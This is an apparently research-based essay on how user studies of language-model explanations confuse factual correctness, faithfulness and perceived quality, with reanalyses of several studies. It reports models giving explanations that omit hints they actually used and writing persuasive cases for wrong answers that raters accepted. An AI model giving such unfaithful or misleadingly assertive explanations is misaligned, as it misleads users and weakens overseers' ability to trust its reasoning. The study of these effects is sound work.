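# Separating correctness from perceived quality in user studies of language-model explanations

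## What people rate when they rate an explanation

Large language models can explain their own answers, as well as things they did not produce, such as a credit score or a software fault. To find out how good these explanations are, researchers often run user studies, in which people read explanations and then rate them, answer questions or make decisions. Ratings are easy to collect and average, but people may rate an explanation highly because it reads well or because it is right, and researchers cannot tell which from the average. Separating the two requires care in the design of the study, the analysis, or both.

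### What a user study looks like

In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), participants answered yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional language model named Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In one version, Theta answered "no" and explained that Brazil has roughly 213 million of the continent's approximately 440 million people, or about 48%. Participants gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it on a seven-point scale. They also rated statements such as "Theta's response offers good justification for its answer" on a seven-point scale.

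Other studies follow the same pattern with different items. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), 234 people from the recruitment site Prolific rated explanations of film recommendations from 1 to 5 on six measures, including satisfaction, transparency and persuasiveness. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kind data scientists use to see what drives a predictive model. Each person saw every chart twice, once alone and once with a text about it by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Average agreement with "I understand how the model works" was 3.61 on a five-point scale without the text and 3.96 with it. This item doesn't measure whether participants did understand the model or whether the text was true.

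### Four things that "correct" can refer to

Someone who calls Theta's response about Brazil correct could mean any of the following.

- The answer is right: fewer than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.
- The facts in the explanation are true: the population figures and the percentage hold up. This is factual correctness, and "correctness" without a qualifier means this from here on.
- The explanation agrees with a reference explanation, which is one that the researchers accept as right for the purposes of the study and use as the standard of comparison. Many papers call it the "ground truth".
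- The explanation is faithful: it describes what actually drove the model's output. If the model had simply memorised the answer and never compared the two populations, its explanation would be true and unfaithful.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "correctness" to mean faithfulness, as is common in research on explainable AI. A reader who takes it to mean truth will misread such papers.

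Right answers with wrong reasons are easy to find. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave four models questions from the Spanish exam for medical specialty training and asked for a reason for or against each option. One question described an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease whose fingertips had recently become clubbed (swollen at the ends). MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, correctly chose lung cancer as the most plausible cause. But it dismissed pulmonary fibrosis because fibrosis supposedly does not usually come with clubbing, when in fact fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of right answers included a bad reason for dismissing at least one wrong option. Another language model graded the reasons, and no physician checked its grades. It sometimes misread a sound objection to a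 negatively worded option, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

Other studies report widely different rates of flawed reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that human checks found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of 117 right answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of right answers from three small models of seven or eight billion parameters. By contrast, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode reasoned correctly almost every time when it had to spot falsified definitions of software terms. Stronger models will presumably make reasoning errors even less often. The important question for a user study, though, is whether the explanations being compared contain such errors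 equally often.

A reason can be valid without matching the reference. On the Spanish exam, the grading model compared each reason with a physician's published commentary. It classified 14% to 18% of the reasons for rejecting an option as the same as the physician's, and 64% to 74% as different but clinically valid. Accepting only reasons that matched the physician's would have excluded most of the valid ones.

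An explanation can also contain only true sentences and still fail to support a correct answer. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model correctly answered a question about the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. The model had to explain its answer by selecting supporting sentences from Wikipedia, but it picked an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi and missed the one that gives the desert's area. Fact-checking the selected sentences would not reveal the omission, but comparing them with the reference explanation would.

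Faithfulness requires another kind of test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 medical exam questions and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited both the facial features and the heart defect. Deleting the heart defect changed its answer, but deleting the facial features did not. The newborn did have those features, so the citation was true, but the answer did not depend on them.

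Across all the models, only 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when removed. That figure may understate how often the models used the concepts they cited, because when a question contains several sufficient clues, removing any one of them can leave the answer unchanged even if the model used them all. Experiments with hints avoid this problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that models frequently base their answers on a hint in the prompt and leave the hint out of their stated reasoning.

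Readers cannot tell from an explanation's text whether it is faithful. Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, imagine a service that recommends *The Bourne Identity* because people with similar tastes liked it, but displays an explanation that cites the film's spy hero. The explanation is right about the film but wrong about why the service recommended it. Schuff and colleagues make the general point that if the system behind a faithful explanation is replaced with one that works differently, the same words become unfaithful but remain just as plausible. Ratings therefore cannot measure faithfulness itself, and anyone who cares about it has to test the model. By contrast, a reader who knows some medicine can catch a false statement about fibrosis and rate the explanation lower.

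### Perceived quality and perceived correctness

Perceived quality is how good participants say an explanation is, usually on rating scales for qualities such as clarity, completeness and soundness. Perceived correctness is whether, or to what extent, participants believe an explanation or answer is right. Both are participants' judgments, and perceived correctness can change when actual correctness does not.

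In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had high-school graduates judge a model's answers to science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. Half of the answers shown to each group were wrong by design. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them, while those who also saw an explanation arguing for each answer accepted 66.0%. With 25 people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain.

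In practice, perceived correctness and perceived quality overlap. Raters who score an explanation's soundness are in effect judging whether it is correct. Items on clarity don't call for that judgment, at least not explicitly, and items on "good justification" fall somewhere in between. A researcher who averages such items combines the two perceptions into one score before the analysis begins.

People can also rate an explanation highly when it barely helps them predict what the model will do. In an experiment in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 and their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Baer and colleagues had 200 participants predict a simulated classifier's decisions from highlighted charts. Participants' self-ratings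 were associated with their actual accuracy only when the highlighting was completely faithful. If this exploratory result holds up, ratings are least informative when explanations aren't completely faithful, which is when researchers most need them.

### A simple causal picture

The method used to produce explanations, such as a particular model or prompt, affects both their style (wording, length, order and tone) and how often they are correct. Style and correctness both affect ratings, so a simple comparison of average ratings between methods combines their effects.

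Random assignment does not solve this, because it makes the groups of readers alike but leaves the texts different in everything that the method changes. Egami and colleagues (2018) make the general point in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* that researchers can usually randomise whole texts but cannot directly manipulate the feature inside the text that they want to study.

Correctness can drop while the form of an explanation stays almost the same, so looking through the explanations for obvious differences does not solve the problem either. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, added an irrelevant passage to graduate economics problems and asked 38 models to explain their answers. The share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. The share that contained an explanation barely changed (93.2% to 92.4%), as did the share in which the answer followed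 from the reasoning shown (85.9% to 84.6%).

In an invented example, method A gives correct explanations 90% of the time and method B 60%. On a seven-point scale, raters give every correct explanation a 6 and every incorrect one a 4, regardless of the method.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct explanations | 90% | 60% |
| Rating of a correct explanation | 6 | 6 |
| Rating of an incorrect explanation | 4 | 4 |
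| Average rating | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 |

Method A scores 0.6 points higher, though readers rate the two methods equally at any given level of correctness. The whole gap arises because more of A's explanations are correct. It equals the difference in the share of correct explanations times the rating lost to an error: (0.9 − 0.6) × (6 − 4) = 0.6. A researcher who concluded that people prefer A's way of writing would be wrong, and adding participants would make the estimate of the gap more precise without correcting that mistake.

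Now suppose readers prefer B's style and rate its explanations half a point higher than A's in both cases, 6.5 when correct and 4.5 when incorrect. B's average is then 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 5.7, below A's 5.8. A still has the higher overall average, even though readers prefer B among both the correct and the incorrect explanations, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

In a study of style, correctness is a confound, a factor that differs between conditions and also affects the outcome, so a researcher can mistake its effect for that of the condition. Strictly speaking, it is also a mediator, because the method itself affects how correct the explanations are. The original example has a total effect of 0.6, an indirect effect through correctness of 0.6 and a direct effect of zero. Truss and colleagues split the effect in their own data similarly and estimated that 0.24 points of a 0.26-point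 gain in trust came through perceived understanding. But perceived understanding is also a rating, so this estimate does not measure how much the correctness of the explanations contributed.

The example also assumes that readers notice errors. If they noticed none, they would give every explanation the same rating, so the two averages would be equal and the study would not detect the difference between a method that is wrong one time in ten and one that is wrong four times in ten.

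### Controlling correctness or measuring it

A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of style can control correctness by making sure, before anyone rates the explanations, that it does not differ between conditions. The researcher can also measure correctness instead, as Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024) note in *How well can a large language model explain business processes*. This means letting correctness vary, recording it for each explanation, and accounting for it in the analysis.

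Researchers separate correctness from perceived quality in four ways. They can have people with domain knowledge label each explanation, for instance as correct, partly correct or wrong. They can also show participants a reference explanation, as in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), where twelve people with a software background saw a short description of the true cause while judging explanations of program failures. A third option is to fix or vary correctness by design, either by using only correct explanations or by planting errors, as *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) did in solutions to school mathematics problems. Finally, researchers can measure correctness and account for it in the analysis, either by comparing correct explanations only with other correct ones or by using regression adjustment to estimate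 the difference between methods at equal correctness.

Expert review can control correctness, if the researcher discards the explanations that fail, or measure it, if the researcher keeps them along with their labels. A reference explanation does neither on its own, because method A is still right 90% of the time and method B 60%. The reference evens out how much readers know, and since it may help them spot errors, it could well widen the gap between the ratings of 6 and 4.

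Sometimes a comparison of ratings should include the effect of correctness. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) separates the effect of documents that have some feature from the effect of the feature itself, and which of these a researcher needs depends on the decision at hand. Feder and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, imagine an online platform that wants to advise its users on how to rephrase offensive posts. The platform needs to know the effect of, say, the word "you" with the rest of the post held constant. A hospital choosing between methods A and B, however, will get each method's errors together with its style, so it should compare the overall ratings of 5.8 and 5.2. Excluding incorrect explanations would make the methods look equal, even though four in ten of the explanations doctors would get from B are incorrect. The hospital should also ask what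 share of each method's explanations is correct (90% for A and 60% for B), because readers take off only two points for an error, and the harm to a patient may be much greater than that suggests.

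## How correctness affects ratings, and how style affects judged correctness

The raters in the invented example took two points off for an incorrect explanation. Real raters also mark down errors, but they miss many of them, and a text's style affects which ones they miss. Most of the experiments used models from before 2025, so their figures for how often models make mistakes are out of date. The findings about readers may hold for longer, though the errors that stronger models still make are presumably harder to spot.

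### Better ratings for right answers

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 136 people to judge whether an AI had correctly answered questions about short passages. Participants usually had an explanation to help them decide. According to one passage, Genghis Khan received the title Khagan after his death, but when asked for his posthumous title, the AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty".

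Each participant was in one of nine conditions. In four, the explanation highlighted words in the passage. One of these marked the answer, one used highlights that people had drawn, and two used calculations from inside BERT, an older and much smaller language model. In three others, the explanation was a text written by other people, a text written by ChatGPT, or a repeat of the relevant sentence from the passage. The last two were controls with no explanation. Every participant saw four correct and four incorrect answers, and the researchers didn't tell them that half were wrong.

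When the answer was correct, participants rated the explanation as better and more helpful, reported less mental effort and took less time. They also made better decisions about correct answers, accepting 515 of 544 (95%), whereas they wrongly accepted 261 of 544 incorrect ones (48%). Participants rated their trust and satisfaction only once, at the end, so the effect of correctness on those ratings is unknown.

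The type of explanation had less consistent effects. Among the three kinds of text, it made no detectable difference to ratings of quality or helpfulness. Among the highlights, people rated the human-drawn ones 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than one of the computed kinds. Effects of correctness were easier to detect than effects of type because everyone saw both correct and incorrect answers but only one type of explanation. With about 15 people per type, the study could easily have missed modest differences between types.

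Correctness and highlighting method also interacted. Participants rated the human-drawn highlights higher in quality than the same kind of computed highlights only when the answer was correct. A researcher who tested only correct answers would therefore reach a different conclusion about whether highlighting method affects perceived quality than one who tested only incorrect answers.

The study can't show whether people reacted to the answer or to the explanation, because each explanation supported the answer it came with, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers took the human-written explanations for incorrect answers from people who had misunderstood the passage, and they told ChatGPT to explain why the given answer was correct, whether or not it was. People who gave low ratings may have been disappointed with the answer, judged a bad explanation fairly, or done some of each. To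 separate these effects, a study would also need to pair good explanations with wrong answers and bad explanations with right ones, which Pafla and colleagues recommend for future work.

In *XplainLLM*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a similar drop in ratings. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain why two smaller models had chosen their answers to commonsense questions. Fifty people from Prolific rated 20 of the explanations on a three-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to 0 to 1. Accuracy ratings averaged 0.87 for explanations of correct predictions and 0.64 for explanations of incorrect ones. Understandability also fell, from 0.91 to 0.74. Judging from the overall averages of 0.84 for accuracy and 0.89 for understandability, only about one rating in eight concerned an incorrect prediction, so the lower scores may come from two or three explanations.

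The accuracy item in this study was meant to measure faithfulness, not factual correctness. Participants rated the statement "This explanation of how the AI model works is accurate", and the guide told them to agree if the explanation reflected the model's decision-making. In one example from the dataset, a model had to describe a man who struggles to show affection, and it chose "unfeeling". The explanation linked this choice to words such as "abiogenesis" and "sneerer", which the researchers' method had identified as influential. A reader can't tell whether "abiogenesis" influenced the model, but can easily see that "unfeeling" is a sensible answer. Raters probably judged the answer instead, which would explain why "accuracy" ratings fell when the prediction was wrong.

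Both studies compare right answers with wrong ones, so neither measures how much a single error within a text lowers its rating. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated this for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked which of ten types of error each of 900 texts contained, and a different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a request lowered it most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

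However, the regression included only the errors that crowdworkers had marked, so any error they overlooked counted as no error. The estimate therefore describes how much an error lowers ratings when people notice it, and the same researchers went on to show that people overlook most errors.

### More missed errors in assertive text

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied style by giving five models of the time a hidden instruction before each request. The instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to use very simple language, or to use very complex language. A baseline version did not specify a style.

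Separate groups of crowdworkers then judged 1,500 outputs. One group gave overall scores, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each output was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, although people tended to rate simple text as less assertive.

If crowdworkers marked fewer errors in assertive text, it could be because the text contained fewer errors or because they missed more of them. The researchers therefore labelled 300 outputs for each type of error themselves and used their labels as an estimate of the true rate. They left out refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% of outputs to 24%.

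| Instruction to the model | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked too few errors under every instruction, even though the authors had told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The shortfall was smallest for cautious text, where they marked more than half as many errors as the authors did, and largest for assertive text, where they marked less than a tenth as many. The assertive outputs were the most accurate by the crowdworkers' count, but by the authors' count they were about twice as likely to contain an error as the cautious ones.

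The instruction about complexity didn't have this effect. Crowdworkers marked roughly the same number of errors in simple and complex text, although the authors found more errors in the simple text.

The authors' percentages appear to correspond to 6 errors in 48 cautious outputs and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The authors also knew what they were testing, and they describe their labels as a useful estimate that isn't strictly unbiased. The first experiment kept the most common verdict among four annotations per output, and the second used a similar procedure, so an error that only one person in four spotted would usually be left out of the crowdworkers' figures. This makes crowdworkers look less observant than they were as individuals, but it doesn't explain why the shortfall was so much larger for assertive text.

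The experiment also shows that it is hard to change style alone. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The instruction about tone had also changed the content, which the researchers could see only because they had labelled the errors independently of the crowd.

### Wrong answers that readers accepted

Four more studies point in the same direction, although none of them varied style while holding everything else constant.

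Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, asked models for persuasive explanations of wrong answers. For each of 500 commonsense questions, they picked the second-best answer and told a model to convince the audience that this answer was definitely correct. Crowdworkers rated how convincing the answer was before and after reading the explanation, using only the scores 1, 3 and 5. GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53. Those by Claude and GPT-3.5 raised it by only 0.06 and 0.10, from higher starting points. All three models are now outdated.

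The crowdworkers also gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen answers that were only slightly worse than the official ones. One question asked what the government sometimes has too much of, and the model had to argue for "trouble". Many people would accept that answer without argument, and an explanation of it could consist entirely of true sentences. When the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo check GPT-4's explanations for persuasion techniques, it detected selective use of evidence in 79% of them and inflated confidence in 38%. If those labels are right, much of the persuasion came from what the explanations left out, which is more a matter of content than style.

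In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) studied errors that ChatGPT made on its own. They put 517 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers, a rate that is now out of date. Twelve programmers also compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They preferred the human answers overall, but chose ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked its misinformation 39% of the time.

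When asked why they had preferred incorrect answers, the programmers mentioned how comprehensive and well-written the answers were. But people aren't always good at identifying the causes of their own preferences, and percentages based on 12 people are rough. ChatGPT's answers were also usually longer, more formal and less negative in tone than the human ones, and they were often wrong. Because these differences occurred together, we can't tell from the study which of them affected the programmers' choices, or by how much.

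Newer models produce convincing errors too. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, gave 24 undergraduates who had taken or were finishing a course on digital circuits ten questions on the subject, with answers from GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku. For each question, the students compared two models' answers and said whether one, both or neither was correct. On the first seven questions, none of the models matched the official solution, yet students called an incorrect response correct in 68% of their judgments.

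In the first question, for example, the circuit was a counter wired to step through 0, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4 before returning to 0. GPT and Claude explained it as an ordinary counter that runs from 0 to 7. Their explanations would have been good ones for an ordinary counter, so a student would have had to trace the signals through the diagram to catch the error.

The researchers attribute the students' mistakes to fluent, confident explanations, but the design doesn't rule out other causes. The students knew which models they were reading and chose which pairs to compare, so a model's reputation could have influenced them. The grading was also strict. On two of the seven questions, the models designed circuits that worked but ignored restrictions on the wiring, and a student who called these correct was at least partly right. Perplexity, an AI system, graded the answers by comparing them with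 the official solutions. A student who calls almost everything correct would also accept most wrong answers whatever their style, so the 68% means little without the corresponding figure for right answers. Palod and colleagues' experiment on false trust has a clearer comparison because one group saw the same answers without explanations.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* is about perceived quality, because the researchers did not ask participants whether the explanations were correct. They compared five ways of prompting a model to explain film recommendations. The baseline prompt included how the system had actually arrived at the film, for instance through a genre it shared with one the user had watched. Another prompt contained an instruction to make the system more transparent to a layperson, but no information about the system or the user, and the model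 invented a viewing history or a favourite genre.

The 216 participants who passed the attention checks rated the invented explanations higher than the factual baseline, with averages of 3.63 and 3.12 out of 5 across all six measures. They were rating recommendations for somebody else, so unlike real users, they couldn't compare the claims with their own tastes.

Participants mostly seem to have rewarded detail rather than falsehood, and ratings were not visibly lower when some of the detail was made up. The baseline texts were about one sentence long, and longer explanations generally got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.46). Explanations from the other three prompts, which included the user's real viewing history, scored between 3.49 and 3.57, close to the invented ones.

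### The halo effect

Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, propose the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of particular qualities, as a reason people mistake fluent text for true text. For example, a teacher who likes an essay may also give it too high a mark for spelling. Elangovan and colleagues connect this with psychology research showing that people are more likely to believe information that is easy to process, for example because of how it is presented or how often they have heard it.

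A halo effect could explain both directions of influence. Readers who realise that an answer is wrong would form a bad impression and rate the explanation as less clear, and readers impressed by a confident text would assume that its facts are right.

The best evidence for this comes from an attention check in the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, in which crowdworkers sometimes saw a text that the model had written for a different request. A summary of the wrong article is irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge the facts regardless of the request. Even so, crowdworkers marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched texts. The researchers suspect that people decided early that the response was bad and then expected errors.

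If that is right, the bad impression didn't affect every judgment, since crowdworkers marked the misplaced texts as no more repetitive and no worse in format. Repetition and format are easy to see, while facts take effort to check, so first impressions may mainly affect judgments of things people haven't looked at closely.

But the second experiment complicates this account. Crowdworkers marked repetition in only 1.2% of the assertive outputs, while the authors found it in 10.5%. For cautious outputs, the figures were much closer, at 2.3% and 4.2%. Anyone can check for repetition by reading the text, so assertiveness apparently made people less critical of the writing as well as the facts. This counts against the simpler explanation that readers treat confidence as a sign that the writer knows the subject. That would make them trust the facts, but it's hard to see why it would make a text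 seem less repetitive.

It's less clear that a halo effect influenced ratings in the studies of right and wrong answers. An argument for a wrong conclusion may be harder to follow than an argument for a right one, in which case the lower understandability score in *XplainLLM* was fair. A study could test this by showing everyone the same explanation and telling only some of them that the answer is wrong. If that group rated the explanation less clear than the others did, the explanation itself couldn't be the cause.

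### Why participants can't supply the control

The effect of correctness on ratings is a reason to control correctness, or at least to measure it. In the recommender study, the four best prompts scored within 0.14 points of each other. If raters take off two points for an error, as in the invented example, a difference of seven percentage points in the share of correct explanations would produce a gap that size (0.07 × 2 = 0.14). Small differences between methods are common in user studies, and a slight imbalance in correctness could create or hide them.

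Researchers cannot control for correctness by asking participants which explanations were correct, because an explanation's style affects their answers.

Suppose an assertive method and a cautious method each produce 100 explanations, of which 20 are wrong. Raters give a 6 to every explanation they believe and a 4 to every one they don't. They believe every correct explanation, but they notice the error in only 5 of the 20 wrong assertive explanations, compared with 15 of the 20 wrong cautious ones.

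| | Assertive method | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanations | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Explanations that raters believe | 95 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Average rating | 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 4 = 5.9 | 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 4 = 5.7 |
| Errors among the explanations that raters believe | 15 of 95 (16%) | 5 of 85 (6%) |

The two methods are equally correct, so the whole gap of 0.2 points comes from style. But a researcher who relies on the raters' verdicts will think that the assertive method is correct 95% of the time and the cautious one 85%. The formula for the part of the gap that correctness explains then gives (0.95 − 0.85) × (6 − 4) = 0.2, so the researcher will wrongly conclude that correctness explains the whole gap.

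If we compare only the explanations that raters believed to be correct, style again seems to make no difference, because they all score 6. Style affects ratings partly through perceived correctness, so holding perceived correctness constant removes that part of the effect. And although the comparison is supposed to involve only correct explanations, 16% of the assertive ones and 6% of the cautious ones are wrong. The problem is worse in the real data from Hosking and colleagues, where the crowd's judgments reversed the order of the methods.

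Getting the correctness verdicts from a separate group doesn't solve the problem either, because that group reads the same texts and is open to the same influence, as the crowdworkers who marked errors were. Asking the same people for both verdicts and quality ratings has a further drawback, since the question about correctness can change the ratings it was meant to help interpret. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, the crowdworkers who had marked errors also gave overall scores, and these were more closely related to the errors than the scores of people who had only given an overall rating.

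Perceived correctness is still worth measuring if the researcher treats it as an outcome. The difference between what the crowd marked and what the authors found revealed the effect of assertiveness. The researcher needs a verdict on correctness that doesn't depend on how convincing participants find the text, both for that comparison and for any control.

Studies often use rating scales instead of such a verdict, even where mistakes are dangerous. Elangovan and colleagues found that 9 of the 19 papers they examined from leading medical journals used ratings of agreement to assess whether a model's output was factually correct and complete. Such a rating is a single overall judgment, which a halo effect can easily distort. The researchers recommend splitting the text into individual facts and checking each one.

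## A study that used both expert review and a reference explanation

In *How well can a large language model explain business processes as perceived by users?* (*Data & Knowledge Engineering*, 2025), Fahland and colleagues studied whether people think better of GPT-4's explanations of business processes when GPT-4 has more information about the process. They noted that an explanation's correctness may interfere with how people perceive it, so they reviewed GPT-4's explanations themselves and showed every participant a reference explanation. Even so, a reader of the paper can't tell whether the explanations in each comparison were equally correct.

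### The parking-fines case

A business process is a series of tasks that an organisation carries out for some purpose, such as approving a loan. Software often logs when each task happens. The researchers' tool, IBM's open-source programming library *SAX4BPM*, derives three descriptions of a process from such a log and puts them into a language model's prompt.

- The process view lists which task follows which, and how often.
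- The causal view lists which tasks affect the timing of which others.
- The feature-importance view lists circumstances that help to predict the outcome, each with a score.

One of the study's three domains was a simulated process for parking fines. The authorities ticket a car parked in a prohibited place without a disabled permit. If the place is also hazardous, such as a crosswalk, they submit an extended fine and call a tow truck. GPT-4 had to explain why fines for hazardous parking take so long to process.

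In the process view, the call for the tow truck comes straight after the extended fine, so GPT-4 could easily infer that the truck has to wait for the paperwork. In the causal view, the truck doesn't have to wait, because both tasks depend on the check for hazardous parking and can happen at the same time. In the feature-importance view, the strongest predictor of delay is filling out the hazardous circumstances (0.9), followed by the choice of towing company (0.6).

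The causal view could therefore keep GPT-4 from making a factual mistake. Correctness is especially hard to hold constant here because the researchers varied something likely to affect it.

### Three pairs of prompts

The researchers recruited volunteers from computer science graduate students at Eindhoven, employees of IBM Research and members of a Reddit forum for surveys, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Each volunteer rated one explanation in each domain. GPT-4 generated the explanations from prompts whose contents differed between the groups.

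| Domain | What GPT-4 explained | Prompt with less information | Prompt with more information | Group that saw the result of the fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza delivery | Why deliveries are late | Feature importance | Feature importance and process | 1 |
| Parking fines | Why fines take so long | Feature importance and process | Feature importance, process and causal | 2 |
| Loan approval | Why loan offers are delayed | Process | Process and causal | 1 |

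For each domain, the questionnaire described the process, posed the question, and gave a reference explanation written by the researchers, with GPT-4's explanation below it. The researchers told participants to judge the quality of GPT-4's explanation against the reference. Their stated aim was "to eliminate reliance on incorrect output". They excluded two people with outlying scores from the 49 who completed the questionnaire, leaving groups of 24 and 23.

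The paper is inconsistent about the parking-fines case. An overview table assigns the causal view to group 2, as above, but a later passage assigns it to group 1. The table is almost certainly right, because the researchers report that extra information raised fidelity and lowered interpretability (their two outcomes) in every domain, and for parking fines this is true only if group 2 had the causal view. If group 1 had it, the study's clearest result would reverse.

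### The rating scale

Because researchers don't agree on how to measure the quality of an explanation, Fahland and colleagues built their own scale. They chose eight dimensions from earlier work and wrote five items for each, or 40 in all. They then used card sorting, in which judges sort the items into the categories they think fit best. If many judges put an item in a category its writer didn't intend, the wording probably needs work.

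The researchers ran three rounds, each with five new judges, and after each round they reworded items that too many judges had misplaced. They then kept the three best items for each dimension, 24 in total. Participants answered all 24 on a seven-point scale in each domain, for a total of 72 ratings each.

Six of the dimensions make up the two outcomes. Fidelity combines completeness, soundness (how truthful the explanation is) and "causability" (whether it gives the reasons for what happened). Interpretability combines clarity, compactness and comprehensibility. The other two dimensions, trust in the language model and curiosity about the problem, were covariates, variables that researchers try to hold constant in an analysis.

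Fidelity in this study is mostly a measure of perceived correctness and completeness. Despite its name, it has little to do with faithfulness, because it concerns the truth about parking fines rather than what drove GPT-4's output. This makes the attempt to control correctness odd, since a careful reader with the reference at hand should give two equally correct and complete explanations about the same fidelity score. A difference would then mean that readers had misjudged one of them or that the control hadn't worked.

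The card sorting also showed some overlap between the dimensions. Judges put the trust and curiosity items in the intended category 96% of the time, compared with 68% for soundness and 47% for comprehensibility. A third of the judges put one of the soundness items under trust, understandably, since one of the trust items is about feeling secure in relying on the tool for correct explanations. The covariate and the outcome both partly measure whether participants think GPT-4 is correct.

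The researchers define comprehensibility partly as how well an explanation fits the reader's understanding of the problem. Participants had just read the reference, so much of their understanding presumably came from it. An explanation that contradicted the reference could therefore lose points for interpretability as well as fidelity, even if it was clear.

### The reported results

Fahland and colleagues conclude that extra information can improve perceived fidelity but somewhat reduce interpretability. They add that the improvement may disappear when people have little trust in the model. The averages for the two domains where they tested the causal view are as follows.

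| | Without the causal view | With the causal view | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fines, fidelity | 3.23 | 3.71 | +0.48 |
| Parking fines, interpretability | 3.63 | 2.56 | −1.07 |
| Loan approval, fidelity | 3.62 | 4.05 | +0.43 |
| Loan approval, interpretability | 3.25 | 3.31 | +0.06 |

The study compared two outcomes in each of three domains. Before the researchers added covariates, only one of the six differences was statistically significant. People found the parking-fines explanation less interpretable when GPT-4 had used the causal view (p < 0.001). The fidelity differences for parking fines (p = 0.11) and loan approval (p = 0.16) were not significant, nor were the two differences for pizza delivery.

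The results changed when the researchers added trust and curiosity to the analysis. They then reported significant effects on both fidelity and interpretability in the parking-fines and loan-approval domains, which they took as evidence that the causal view mattered.

But the tests they cite don't isolate the effect of the causal view. Each is reported as F(3,44), where the 3 means that it tests three predictors together: which explanation people saw, how much they trusted the model and how curious they were. A significant result shows that at least one of the three is related to the ratings, but not which one.

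The clearest example is interpretability in the loan-approval domain. With trust and curiosity held constant, the two groups' averages were nearly the same, at 3.27 and 3.31. Yet the test gave F = 10.56 with p < 0.001, and the researchers concluded that the type of information had a substantial effect. That result came from trust, which had an effect size of 0.42 on the researchers' own measure, while all three predictors together had 0.424, so the type of information explained almost nothing.

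People who trust GPT-4 more also rate its explanations more highly, which is unsurprising because the trust items and the explanation items both cover accuracy.

### What the adjusted averages support

The paper does contain enough information for a rough test of the prompt itself. It gives an adjusted average for each group, which estimates what the group's rating would have been if both groups had reported the same trust and curiosity. It also gives each average's standard error, a measure of how much the average would vary by chance between samples of participants. The standard error of a difference is roughly the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If the difference is at least twice its own standard error, it is significant by the usual convention.

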